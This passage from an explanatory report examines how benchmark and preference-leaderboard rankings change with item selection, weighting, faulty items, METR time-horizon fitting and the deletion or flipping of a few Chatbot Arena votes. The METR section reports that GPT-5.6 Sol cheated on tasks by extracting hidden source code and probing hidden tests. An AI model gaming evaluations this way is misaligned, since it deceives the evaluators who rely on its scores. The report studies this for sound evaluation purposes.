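A ranking decided by fewer items can be just as reliable, because chance differences between the systems' totals are also smaller. If two equally good systems get different results on m items, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about √m items. With 104 such items, that is about 10 items, or 2 points, and with 40 it is about 6 items, or 1.3 points. But leads near the top of a benchmark also tend to be small, so whoever selects the items can change the order by changing only a few of them.

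Esposito and Zhang put this into a formal model. In it, an item's power to separate the best systems is

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and φ is a function that peaks at zero. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have trained on the item or tuned their systems to it. Easy items stop separating systems once c has passed them, and very hard ones do not separate them yet. As c rises, the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones, which few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than derive, that the cost of writing such items rises ever faster with difficulty.

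*Benchmark Health Index* estimates how well a benchmark separates models by counting the pairs whose published scores differ by more than 2 percent of the range between the highest and lowest score. By this measure, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, separates 91 percent of pairs among 56 models. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, separates 62 percent among ten. The threshold does not test whether a difference could be due to chance, and the result depends on which models have reported scores. HumanEval, an older coding test, separates every pair, but only four models had reported scores.

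### Hard items, one model's failures and compressed sets

When a benchmark becomes too easy, evaluators often keep only the hard items. Dropping items that every system passes, as Artificial Analysis did with 30 CritPt problems, does not affect the order, but dropping items that *most* systems pass can. Suppose system A passes 90 percent of 700 easy items and 20 percent of 300 hard ones, while system B passes 80 percent and 25 percent. A leads by 690 to 635 on the full test, but B leads by 75 to 60 on the hard items. The full test is probably the better guide for choosing a system for routine work, while the hard items are the better guide to which system can do the most difficult work.

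Another method keeps the items that one model fails, usually to build a test that is hard for the best model at the time. This can put that model last even if it is as good as its rivals. Suppose A and B have the same chance of passing each of 1,000 items: they always pass 500, pass 400 half the time, and never pass 100. In one run, A fails about 300 items, and the evaluator keeps those as the new test. A's score on it, taken from that run, is zero. B passes about 100 of the 300, or 33 percent, and so would A if the evaluator ran it again.

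A rerun fixes the problem only when the failures were due to chance. Suppose A and B each reliably pass 700 of 1,000 items, and their failures are unrelated. B then passes about 210 of the 300 items that A fails. On a new test made of those 300 items, B scores about 70 percent and A scores zero every time, although they tie on the full test. Models built from A, or trained on similar data, will probably share many of its failures and also score badly, so the new test partly ranks models by how little they resemble A.

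Evaluators also compress benchmarks to save money, by looking for a small subset of items that reproduces the full ranking. They often keep the most discriminating items, which strong systems pass much more often than weak ones. But they need a ranking to decide which systems are strong. Suppose A leads B by five items, with 30 that only A passes and 25 that only B passes. The removal count is six. If A is also the stronger system overall, the items that only B passes tend to look like poor discriminators. A compressed set might keep 20 of the items that only A passes and five of those that only B passes. A's lead would then grow to 15 items and the removal count to 16, even though the test is shorter and there is no new evidence that A is better.

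Evaluators would expose much of this effect if they chose the items using one group of systems and checked the ranking on another. This check would not help a new system whose strengths lie in the discarded items. Compressed sets also tend to keep items that are sensitive to the harness.

### Removing a redundant benchmark

Many leaderboards average whole benchmarks, so choosing which benchmarks to include has the same effect on a larger scale. Sha and Zhao's main example is version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The leaderboard averaged six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles), MATH, GPQA (science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects). The data cover 4,576 models.

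Sha and Zhao measure redundancy with what they call effective dimensionality (ED). They split the variation in the scores into uncorrelated components and calculate

ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variation. Six equally important components would give 6, and a single one would give 1. On this leaderboard, one component accounts for 75.6 percent of the variation and ED is 1.7. BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap most, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96.

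Sha and Zhao then removed MMLU-Pro, which seems to add almost nothing to the other five benchmarks. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, a model based on Qwen2.5-72B took first place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

There are two possible reasons for the leader's fall. With six equal weights, BBH and MMLU-Pro together make up a third of the average. After MMLU-Pro is removed, BBH alone makes up a fifth, so a model that is good at whatever both of them measure loses some of its advantage. The leader may also have done better on MMLU-Pro than its closest rivals. A correlation of 0.96 across thousands of models, from very weak to very strong, still allows differences among the top few. Sha and Zhao emphasise the double counting, but the removal alone cannot distinguish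 between the two explanations.

They also kept all six benchmarks and drew 10,000 sets of random weights. A setting called the concentration controls how close the weights stay to equal. The middle column below is calculated from that setting. Equal weights would be 16.7 percent each.

| Concentration | Standard deviation of each weight | Trials with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |
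| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

The 38 percent figure comes from treating every possible set of weights as equally likely, including many that no evaluator would choose. In those trials, 23 different models came first at least once. The 12 percent figure is probably more useful. It is how often the leader loses first place when the weights vary by about five percentage points, and a weight of 12 or 22 percent is as easy to defend as 16.7 percent. The leader also ranks only 441st on MATH, so it is a poor choice for mathematics. However, many entries on open leaderboards are variants of the same few models, so some changes at the top may be swaps between closely related models.

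The choice of benchmarks can affect a ranking much more than these small changes in weight. The best set of four benchmarks reproduces the full ranking with a tau of 0.943, and the worst with a tau of 0.764. Sha and Zhao conclude that selection affects the ranking more than weighting does. Their conclusion partly depends on how far the evaluator lets the weights vary, since leaving out a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

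Labels are a poor guide to which items are redundant. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an ED of 1.1, so for current models they are almost a single test. In BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, ED is about 18 for 100 tasks that use the same software library and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. When Sha and Zhao picked the 100 tasks with the most similar pass/fail results, ED dropped to about 10. Compression by discrimination probably has a similar effect, because items whose results match the overall ranking also tend to match each other. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that the absolute values are too high. Only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions stand out from what shuffled data would produce.

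### Diverse tasks make a less stable ranking

Removing redundant tasks can make a benchmark's ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, find that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models, the more easily the combined ranking changes. If model A beats model B on every task, A ranks higher with any positive weights. But if A leads by 4 points on coding and B leads by 3 on mathematics, A ranks higher with equal weights, and B ranks higher once mathematics gets more than about 57 percent of the weight. Changing the weights can swap two models only if the tasks disagree about their order, so more disagreement means that more pairs can swap.

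Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings look random. For stability, they ask what would happen if an evaluator replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share a of the answers stays intact, a model that scored s now scores

as + (1 − a)g

where g is the score from guessing. The second term is the same for every model, so the order on that task survives and the gaps shrink by the factor a. In an average over tasks, this has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task the weight a. Zhang and Hardt then search for the combination of weights that changes the ranking most.

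| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed in the worst case found | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, earlier version | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE (harder successor to GLUE) | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |

Across the benchmarks tested, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. Two of the plotted benchmarks are artificial extremes, one that repeats a single task 100 times and one with random scores. The correlations probably include these two, and if so, they are stronger than they would be for the real benchmarks alone.

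Zhang and Hardt call the changes "irrelevant" because the order of models on each task stays the same. But in the main test one task can count up to 100 times as much as another, and few people would call that trivial. When no task can count more than twice as much as another, the worst case for the Open LLM Leaderboard still reverses 13 percent of model pairs and moves one model about 45 places. That is a large effect for a twofold difference in weight, although it comes from a deliberate search for bad cases.

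Zhang and Hardt found this leaderboard to be very diverse, while Sha and Zhao found its successor highly redundant. The benchmarks had changed, but so had the set of models, since Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100. When models range from very weak to very strong, the strong ones do better at nearly everything, so the tasks rank them similarly. Among models of similar strength, the tasks often produce different rankings. Sha and Zhao report a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188 mostly well-known ones. The order near the top, which people care about most, therefore depends on comparisons where the tasks disagree more than they do across all models.

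Averaging does not resolve that kind of disagreement. If two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, their equal-weight average correlates with each of them at

√((1 + ρ)/2)

and no other positive weights do better for both. At ρ = −0.64 this is 0.42, so the average is a weak guide to either ability. At 0.96 it is 0.99.

Ranking models by win rate instead of average score creates a different kind of instability. HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, ranked models by how often they beat the others across tasks. Zhang and Hardt show that with this method, adding a model can change the order of the existing ones. In their example, three models are compared on nine tasks, and the first two tie with ten wins each. A fourth model is then added, which beats the first on three tasks and the second on none. The second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16, although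 neither model's results have changed on any task. (The paper prints 17, but its own rankings give 16.) In more than half of the eleven benchmarks of this type that they tested, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the top group.

### Faulty items

An item with a wrong answer key or a test that rejects correct solutions can lower every system's score without changing the ranking. If no system passes the item, the only loss is any difference between systems that a sound item might have shown. If such faults are spread evenly across a benchmark, they reduce the scores and the gaps between them by about the same proportion.

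Faulty items can change the order when they are concentrated in one kind of task. In the example where A leads by 4 points in coding and B leads by 3 points in mathematics, suppose that faults make 30 percent of the coding items impossible to pass, regardless of which system would have done better on them. A's coding lead shrinks to 2.8 points, and B moves ahead overall. Faults can also affect systems differently on the same item. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, it favours a system that happens to produce that solution or was trained on it.

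Selecting hard items raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass. If a system solves half of the sound items, about one in ten of its failures is due to a faulty item. If it solves 99 percent of them, more than eight in ten are. An evaluator who keeps only the items that the best systems fail will therefore keep the faulty items and discard most of the sound ones. For the same reason, an audit that examines only failed items will find a higher share of faults than the whole benchmark contains.

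The share of faulty items alone doesn't show whether a ranking is wrong. Suppose 40 of 500 items separate the top two systems, 23 that only A passes and 17 that only B passes. Two hundred faulty items on which both systems got the same mark would not affect A's recorded lead of six items, but seven faulty items among A's 23 would put B ahead once removed. An evaluator has to rescore the same answers without the faulty items to find out whether the faults changed the systems' order or only their scores. Sometimes the fault is in the standard the systems are measured against, as with the SWE-Perf tasks whose expert patches hardly changed the running time.

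### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports results in units of human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* has compared the growth of these horizons to Moore's law, so the estimates for the strongest models attract a lot of attention.

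*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 228 tasks in the current test: 66 software actions that take people less than a minute, 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and five research-engineering projects. The longest take about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. Of the 162 tasks in the last two groups, 66 have no valid measured time, so their lengths are expert estimates.

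METR then fits a curve for each model. If t is the length of a task in minutes and p is the model's chance of completing it,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how much its chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

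Models can rank differently on the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. A model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50 percent horizon of 64 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 24 minutes. A model with α = 3.5 and β = 0.55 has horizons of about 82 and 14 minutes. The second model therefore ranks higher at 50 percent reliability but lower at 80 percent.

This cannot happen if all models have the same β. Ranking by time horizon is then identical to ranking by average success rate, as long as every model takes the same tasks with the same weights. The fitting procedure chooses α so that the predicted number of successes equals the actual number, and a higher α always means more predicted successes, so the curve converts averages into hours without changing their order. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's separate β for each model on 11 of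 12 measures. For most purposes, then, the choice of tasks affects the horizon ranking the same way it affects an ordinary average.

### Why a few long tasks decide the horizon of a strong model

A model with a true horizon of 16 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80 percent horizon about a fifth as long. It completes a one-minute task 99.7 percent of the time, a 15-minute task 97 percent, a two-hour task 86 percent and a 16-hour task 50 percent. Success on a one-minute task is so likely that it provides almost no evidence of how strong the model is. A task's information about α is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. One 16-hour task therefore provides about ten times as much information as a 15-minute task, and more than all 66 of the shortest tasks combined.

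To see how much depends on the long tasks, suppose that ten of them take 16 hours each and ignore all the others. With β fixed at 0.6, the number that the model completes gives these horizons:

| Completed, out of ten 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours |
| 9 | 203 hours |
| 10 | No finite value |

In a real fit, the shorter tasks would reduce these swings somewhat, but they cannot show where a model's success rate falls to one half if the model still completes most of them. The further the horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, the more its estimate depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape.

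METR has few long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* fits a curve to the 96 longer tasks with measured times. The curve implies that only about one in 25 of the tasks longer than four hours would take more than 16 hours. This share is calculated from the fit rather than counted, but it suggests that a handful of tasks determine the estimate for a model near or above the 16-hour level.

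METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add less information than they might seem to. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of all sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent and the fitted curve were right. Six runs of one long task are therefore much closer to one observation than to six. The tasks also belong to only 79 families of related problems, and models tend to do similarly well on tasks from the same family.

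On 8 May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the plot as having ended with that model. METR has published a result for one later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a separate post, but does not consider the figures robust.

The length scale also has weaknesses for shorter tasks. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between log length and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects the distances between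 models. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the result matched METR's values almost exactly after rescaling. They also note that longer tasks, if METR could build them, might not follow the current relation between length and difficulty.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had to decide which of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes to count before the choice of curve could matter much. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type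 of harness.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If it counts as success, the model's estimate is nine times the length of the longest task in the test. The same attempts can therefore put the model below or far above its rivals, depending on how cheating is scored.

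Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the task done as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a month or more of human work for finding a loophole in the test. Discarding the attempts removes items according to how this one model behaved on them, so it isn't neutral either. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval grew to more than five years of full-time work.

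METR's standard rule is probably the most sensible of the three for a ranking, because it applies the same definition of success to every model. But it still depends on METR catching the cheating, so a model that exploits a bug unnoticed gets a longer horizon than one that does so openly. METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect how often models cheat. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on any of the three values.

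## How few votes decide first place on a preference leaderboard

Votes on a preference leaderboard are harder to average than marks on a fixed test, because each vote compares only two models and the models do not all face the same opponents. A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak ones. Chatbot Arena and similar sites correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that users prefer it to model j with probability

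pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2.94 gives it 95 percent. Only the differences between scores matter, so Chatbot Arena can, without changing the order, multiply its scores by 400 and shift them to put a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

To find the scores, the evaluator looks for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Let yₙ be 1 if the first-named model won vote n and 0 if it lost, and let pₙ be its predicted chance of winning. The logarithm of the likelihood is

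log L = Σ [yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ)]

and a computer adjusts the scores until this sum is as large as possible.

Users can also declare a tie, as they did in about 31 percent of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues analysed. An evaluator can discard the ties or, as Chatbot Arena does, enter every vote twice. A decisive vote then counts as two wins for the winner, and a tie counts as one win for each side, which has the same effect as setting yₙ to one half for a tie.

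### Why upsets move the scores most

The pull of vote n on the first-named model's score is yₙ − pₙ, the outcome minus its predicted probability. If the score rises slightly, the vote's log-likelihood changes in proportion to this difference. The table gives the pull on the favourite's score for different results.

| Favourite's predicted chance | Favourite wins | Favourite loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
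| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 95% | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.99 | −0.49 |

When the scores give a model a 95 percent chance of winning a vote, a loss pulls its score down nineteen times as hard as a win pulls it up. In the final fit, the pulls on each model cancel out, so its wins equal the number that the scores predict. For example, if a model wins 95 of 100 such votes, each win pulls its score up by 0.05 and each loss pulls it down by 0.95, for a total of 4.75 in each direction.

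The more information a model's votes already provide about its strength, the less a single vote moves its score. A rough measure of that information is I, the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes, where p is the predicted chance that the model wins. Deleting a vote changes the score by about the vote's pull divided by I, and the standard error of the score is about 1/√I. Suppose a model has 4,000 votes that contribute 0.2 each on average, so I is 800. Deleting one loss in a matchup the model had a 95 percent chance of winning raises its score by about 0.95/800, or 0.0012. The standard error is about 0.035, roughly thirty times as large.

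### Finding the votes to delete

An exact search is impractical here too, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose just 57 of the Chatbot Arena votes, according to MIT News. Huang and colleagues instead adapt the approximate maximum influence perturbation, the usual shortcut of adding up estimated influences.

The method relies on influence functions, which measure how fast a result changes as the weight of one data point shrinks. For the Bradley–Terry model, deleting vote n changes the whole list of scores by approximately

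−(yₙ − pₙ) H⁻¹xₙ

Here xₙ is a list with 1 for the first-named model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. H is a matrix version of the information, the sum of pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ over all votes. The formula contains the same pull as before, but H⁻¹ also accounts for how a change in one model's score affects the scores of its opponents, their opponents and so on.

Suppose model A leads model B. Huang and colleagues first fit the scores to all the votes and use the formula to estimate how much each deletion would change A's lead. They then select the votes whose deletion is estimated to reduce the lead most, up to a chosen share of the data. These votes need not be between A and B. Because the sum of the estimates is only approximate, they delete the selected votes and fit the scores again to check whether B now ranks above A.

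To test whether the same k models stay at the top, they apply this procedure to pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside. With 64 models, there are 63 such pairs for first place and 295 for the top five. They start with the closest pair and stop at the first reversal. With about 50,000 votes, the tests for first place and the top five took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

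When a search succeeds, the number of votes it deleted is an upper limit on the removal count. A failed search does not prove that the ranking is robust, mainly because votes that matter a great deal together can each appear unimportant alone, a problem called masking. For instance, if ten similar upsets hold down a model's score, deleting one may change little because the other nine remain. Huang and colleagues did not use searches that delete one vote at a time and recalculate after each, which could find more of these cases.

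### Results for nine data sets

Huang and colleagues found a set of votes or matches that changed first place in all nine data sets they tested. Two of these are records of professional basketball (NBA) and men's tennis (ATP). MT-bench is a smaller collection in which 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students, compared answers to prepared questions. The ranking in the last column uses confidence intervals, so several models can share first place. A change in that column means that a model joined or left the group in first place.

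| Data | Votes or matches | Deletions that changed first place | Share | Deletions that changed the group sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% | 29 |
| NBA, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | Not given |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
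| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, LLM as judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| ATP, ten players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | Not given |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Careless voting cannot fully explain why so few votes decide first place. Basketball results don't depend on voters, yet 17 games out of almost 110,000 decide which team ranks first. The Chatbot Arena ranking is also fragile when an LLM judges the answers.

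The number of votes that must be deleted to change the ranking can be higher or lower further down the list, depending on the gap between the models on either side of the cutoff. On Chatbot Arena, it took 29 deletions to change the top three, three to change the top five, and one to change the top ten. Without one of its wins over Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini Pro fell from tenth place to eleventh.

The share of votes that must be removed to change first place is hard to compare between large and small data sets. In the simplest case, two models have N decisive votes between them, and the number to remove is the lead plus one, as on a pass/fail test. A lead of z standard errors is z√N votes, so the share to remove is about z/√N. For the same z, that share is about four times as large with 3,355 votes as with 57,477. Expressed as a percentage, the six tennis matches make that ranking look robust mainly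 because the data set has so few matches.

MT-bench has a nearly 800-fold advantage over Chatbot Arena in the table, and size accounts for only a small part of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully written questions explain the advantage. Those may have helped, but the top two models on MT-bench were also further apart. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 63 percent of its votes against Claude-v1, while the leader on Chatbot Arena won 55 percent against the runner-up. Huang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of vote quality from the effect of the choice of models.

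On Chatbot Arena, the treatment of ties seems to have decided which model came first. In a September 2025 version of their study, Huang and colleagues discarded ties. GPT-4-0125-preview then led GPT-4-1106-preview, and deleting nine votes reversed the order. In the later version, which includes ties, deleting two votes was enough. That version is inconsistent about which model led, but GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both deleted votes. Deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have been ahead before the deletions.

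### The two votes

In one of the two votes, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip, Python's standard installer. GPT-4-0125-preview gave a full guide with code, from setting up the folders to publishing the result. The user voted for 22nd-place Vicuna-13b, which gave a short outline that broke off mid-sentence.

The other user, a computer science student, wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview's ten suggestions included a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, in 45th place, also listed ten, but most were general AI projects, such as chatbots and shopping recommendations, with little connection to C++. The student preferred StripedHyena's list.

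Huang and colleagues had a later model, GPT-5.1, rate how easy it was to tell the answers apart, on a scale where 5 means one is clearly better. It rated the first pair 4.5 and the second 5, and favoured GPT-4-0125-preview both times. One LLM's opinion is not strong evidence, and a student who asked for creative ideas may really have liked the chatbots. Broderick told MIT News that the users may have mis-clicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

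The study does not show that such mistakes are common. The search looks for the votes with the most influence on the ranking, which are those where a weak model beat a strong one, so it would find odd votes even if nearly all the others were sensible. Two other losses to similarly weak models would probably have had the same effect, because the Bradley–Terry model does not use the text of the prompts and answers.

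Some influential votes look like ordinary judgments. In the September 2025 version, deleting five of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's wins over GPT-4-1106-preview pushed Qwen out of the top five. In one of these votes, the user had asked how to install Python packages with a tool called Poetry. Both replies began with nearly the same description of the tool, and a user could reasonably have chosen either. The vote strongly affected the ranking only because Qwen's opponent was near the top.

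### Adding and flipping votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, by Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) of the University of Waterloo, uses the same kind of influence estimates to delete votes, add new ones or swap the winner and loser in existing ones. The researchers searched for the fewest changes that would put a different model first, changing at most 5 percent of the data.

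| Data | Deletions | Flips | Additions, with a free choice of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM as judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| Webdev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 46 | None found |
| ATP | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Flipping votes takes the fewest changes because a flip changes a decisive vote's pull by 1, however likely the result was, while a deletion only removes the pull the vote had. In an evenly matched vote that pull is 0.5, so one flip has the same effect as two deletions, as on Vision Arena and MT-bench. When a model with a 95 percent chance of winning loses, the pull is 0.95, so a flip achieves little more than a deletion.

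Adding nine votes to Chatbot Arena changed first place even when the higher-ranked model had to win each added matchup. Collecting more ordinary votes for some pairs of models than for others could therefore change the leader without anyone casting a false vote.

The Waterloo search found five deletions for Chatbot Arena and Huang and colleagues found two, although both teams used the same 57,477 votes and treated ties the same way. Each number is only an upper limit, because each search can overlook a smaller set. Huang and colleagues deleted their two votes, fitted the scores again and saw the order change. The removal count in their fit is therefore at most two, and the Waterloo search most likely missed the smaller set.

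Oyarhoseini and colleagues do not explain why their search needed more votes. They used a slightly different estimate, a one-step Newton correction, which also accounts for the information lost when a vote is deleted. This correction is tiny for one vote among thousands. A small difference in how the two teams fitted the scores is at least as likely a cause, since the original lead was only about two votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues' deletion counts also look too high on other leaderboards. They reported 50 deletions on Vision Arena and 179 on Webdev Arena, while Huang and colleagues needed 28 and 18.

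### A stricter test

When one model moves just above another, the new order may be as uncertain as the old one. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if the promoted model gains a clear lead, meaning that the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval lies above the upper end of the other model's interval.

Passing the stricter test took about 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, deletions rose from 2 to 19 and flips from 1 to 12. For deletions, the ratio was about 5 on MT-bench but 114 on Webdev Arena, although the Webdev search may again have missed better choices. On the tennis data, no set of deletions within the 5 percent limit passed the stricter test.

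In each data set, the team tested the pair of neighbours that needed the smallest shift for their result to change, which on Chatbot Arena meant 22nd and 23rd place, so these figures don't apply to first place. By the rough formula for the effect of a deletion, 19 deletions can create so clear a lead only if at least one of the two models has few votes, probably no more than several hundred. The result is still a warning about confidence intervals, since deleting 19 chosen votes out of 57,477 could produce an apparently significant difference between two models that were almost level.

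The ranking as a whole is much more stable than its individual places. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 flips to disrupt the entire Chatbot Arena order, Kendall's tau fell only to about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

### Does it matter if near-equals swap places?

The two models that changed places on Chatbot Arena were successive versions of GPT-4. The two-vote result may show only that they were practically tied, and the arithmetic supports this. If each had an information value of 800, as in the earlier example, deleting two upsets would change the gap between them by about 0.0024, enough to move a model's chance of beating the other from 50 percent to 50.06 percent. Reversing a lead just large enough to be statistically significant would take about 80 such deletions.

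Huang and colleagues tested the objection by removing close rivals. After they removed all votes involving the runner-up, replacing the leader took 38 further deletions. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, or 0.11 percent of the original votes. First place is therefore harder to change than the earlier result of two votes suggests, but a few dozen votes could still give it to a model that was not virtually tied with the leader. The test itself may explain part of this remaining sensitivity, because removing the rivals also removes the leader's votes against them, so each remaining vote counts for more.

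Letting models with overlapping confidence intervals share first place solves part of the problem, because a swap between two near-equals then has no effect. On Chatbot Arena, it took 29 deleted votes to bring another model into the leading group. But this kind of ranking can also be easier to change than a simple ranking, because a model joins the group as soon as its interval overlaps the leader's and does not have to overtake anyone. On Search Arena, it took 25 deletions, compared with 61 for the simple ranking.

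Removing a small share of votes can reverse an order even when that order is unlikely to be due to chance, as in the invented 10,000-item test. In the slides for their conference talk, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1 percent of the data can change it. Suppose that users prefer A to B in 50.4 percent of votes. A's lead is 0.8 percent of the votes, so deleting slightly more than that share, all from votes for A, reverses the order whether there are ten thousand votes or a million. With 10,000 votes, the lead is 80 votes and the standard error is 100, so the order could easily be due to chance. With a million, the lead is 8,000 votes and the standard error is 1,000, so A is almost certainly the users' favourite, though by a tiny margin, but the result still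 fails the 1 percent rule.

The objection is therefore mostly right for users, since someone who picks the second GPT-4 model instead of the first loses almost nothing. It is a weaker defense of a company that advertises first place, because the advertisement implies a difference that the votes do not establish.

### Old votes and a live leaderboard

Both studies use a historical sample of Chatbot Arena data, with models such as Vicuna-13b that are no longer considered leading. By the time of the 2025 vote-rigging experiments, the live site had about 1.7 million votes, roughly thirty times as many. The share of votes that must be deleted to change the leader depends on the gap between the top two models, so there is no reason to expect it to have stayed at 0.0035 percent. If it had, 59 deletions would have been enough.

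The sensitivity of first place to a few votes "does not disappear as data accrues" and depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, according to the abstract of a keynote on the study by Huang and colleagues. As the 50.4 percent example shows, extra votes make a small lead more certain but not larger. First place is secure even under worst-case removal if the top two models are far apart, but a small share of the votes will still decide it if they are nearly equal, however many votes there are.

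A live leaderboard also keeps adding and retiring models. A new model may have only a few hundred votes, however many the site has in total, so each upset moves its score much more than an established model's. Retiring a model removes all the wins and losses against it from the other models' records. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with 6.2 percent of the votes, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

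## Manipulating a preference leaderboard

On a live preference leaderboard, anyone can add votes and choose prompts, and companies decide which models to enter. Each of these actions can change a model's rank without changing the model, because the Bradley–Terry ranking method works much like the Borda count, a voting rule with well-known weaknesses.

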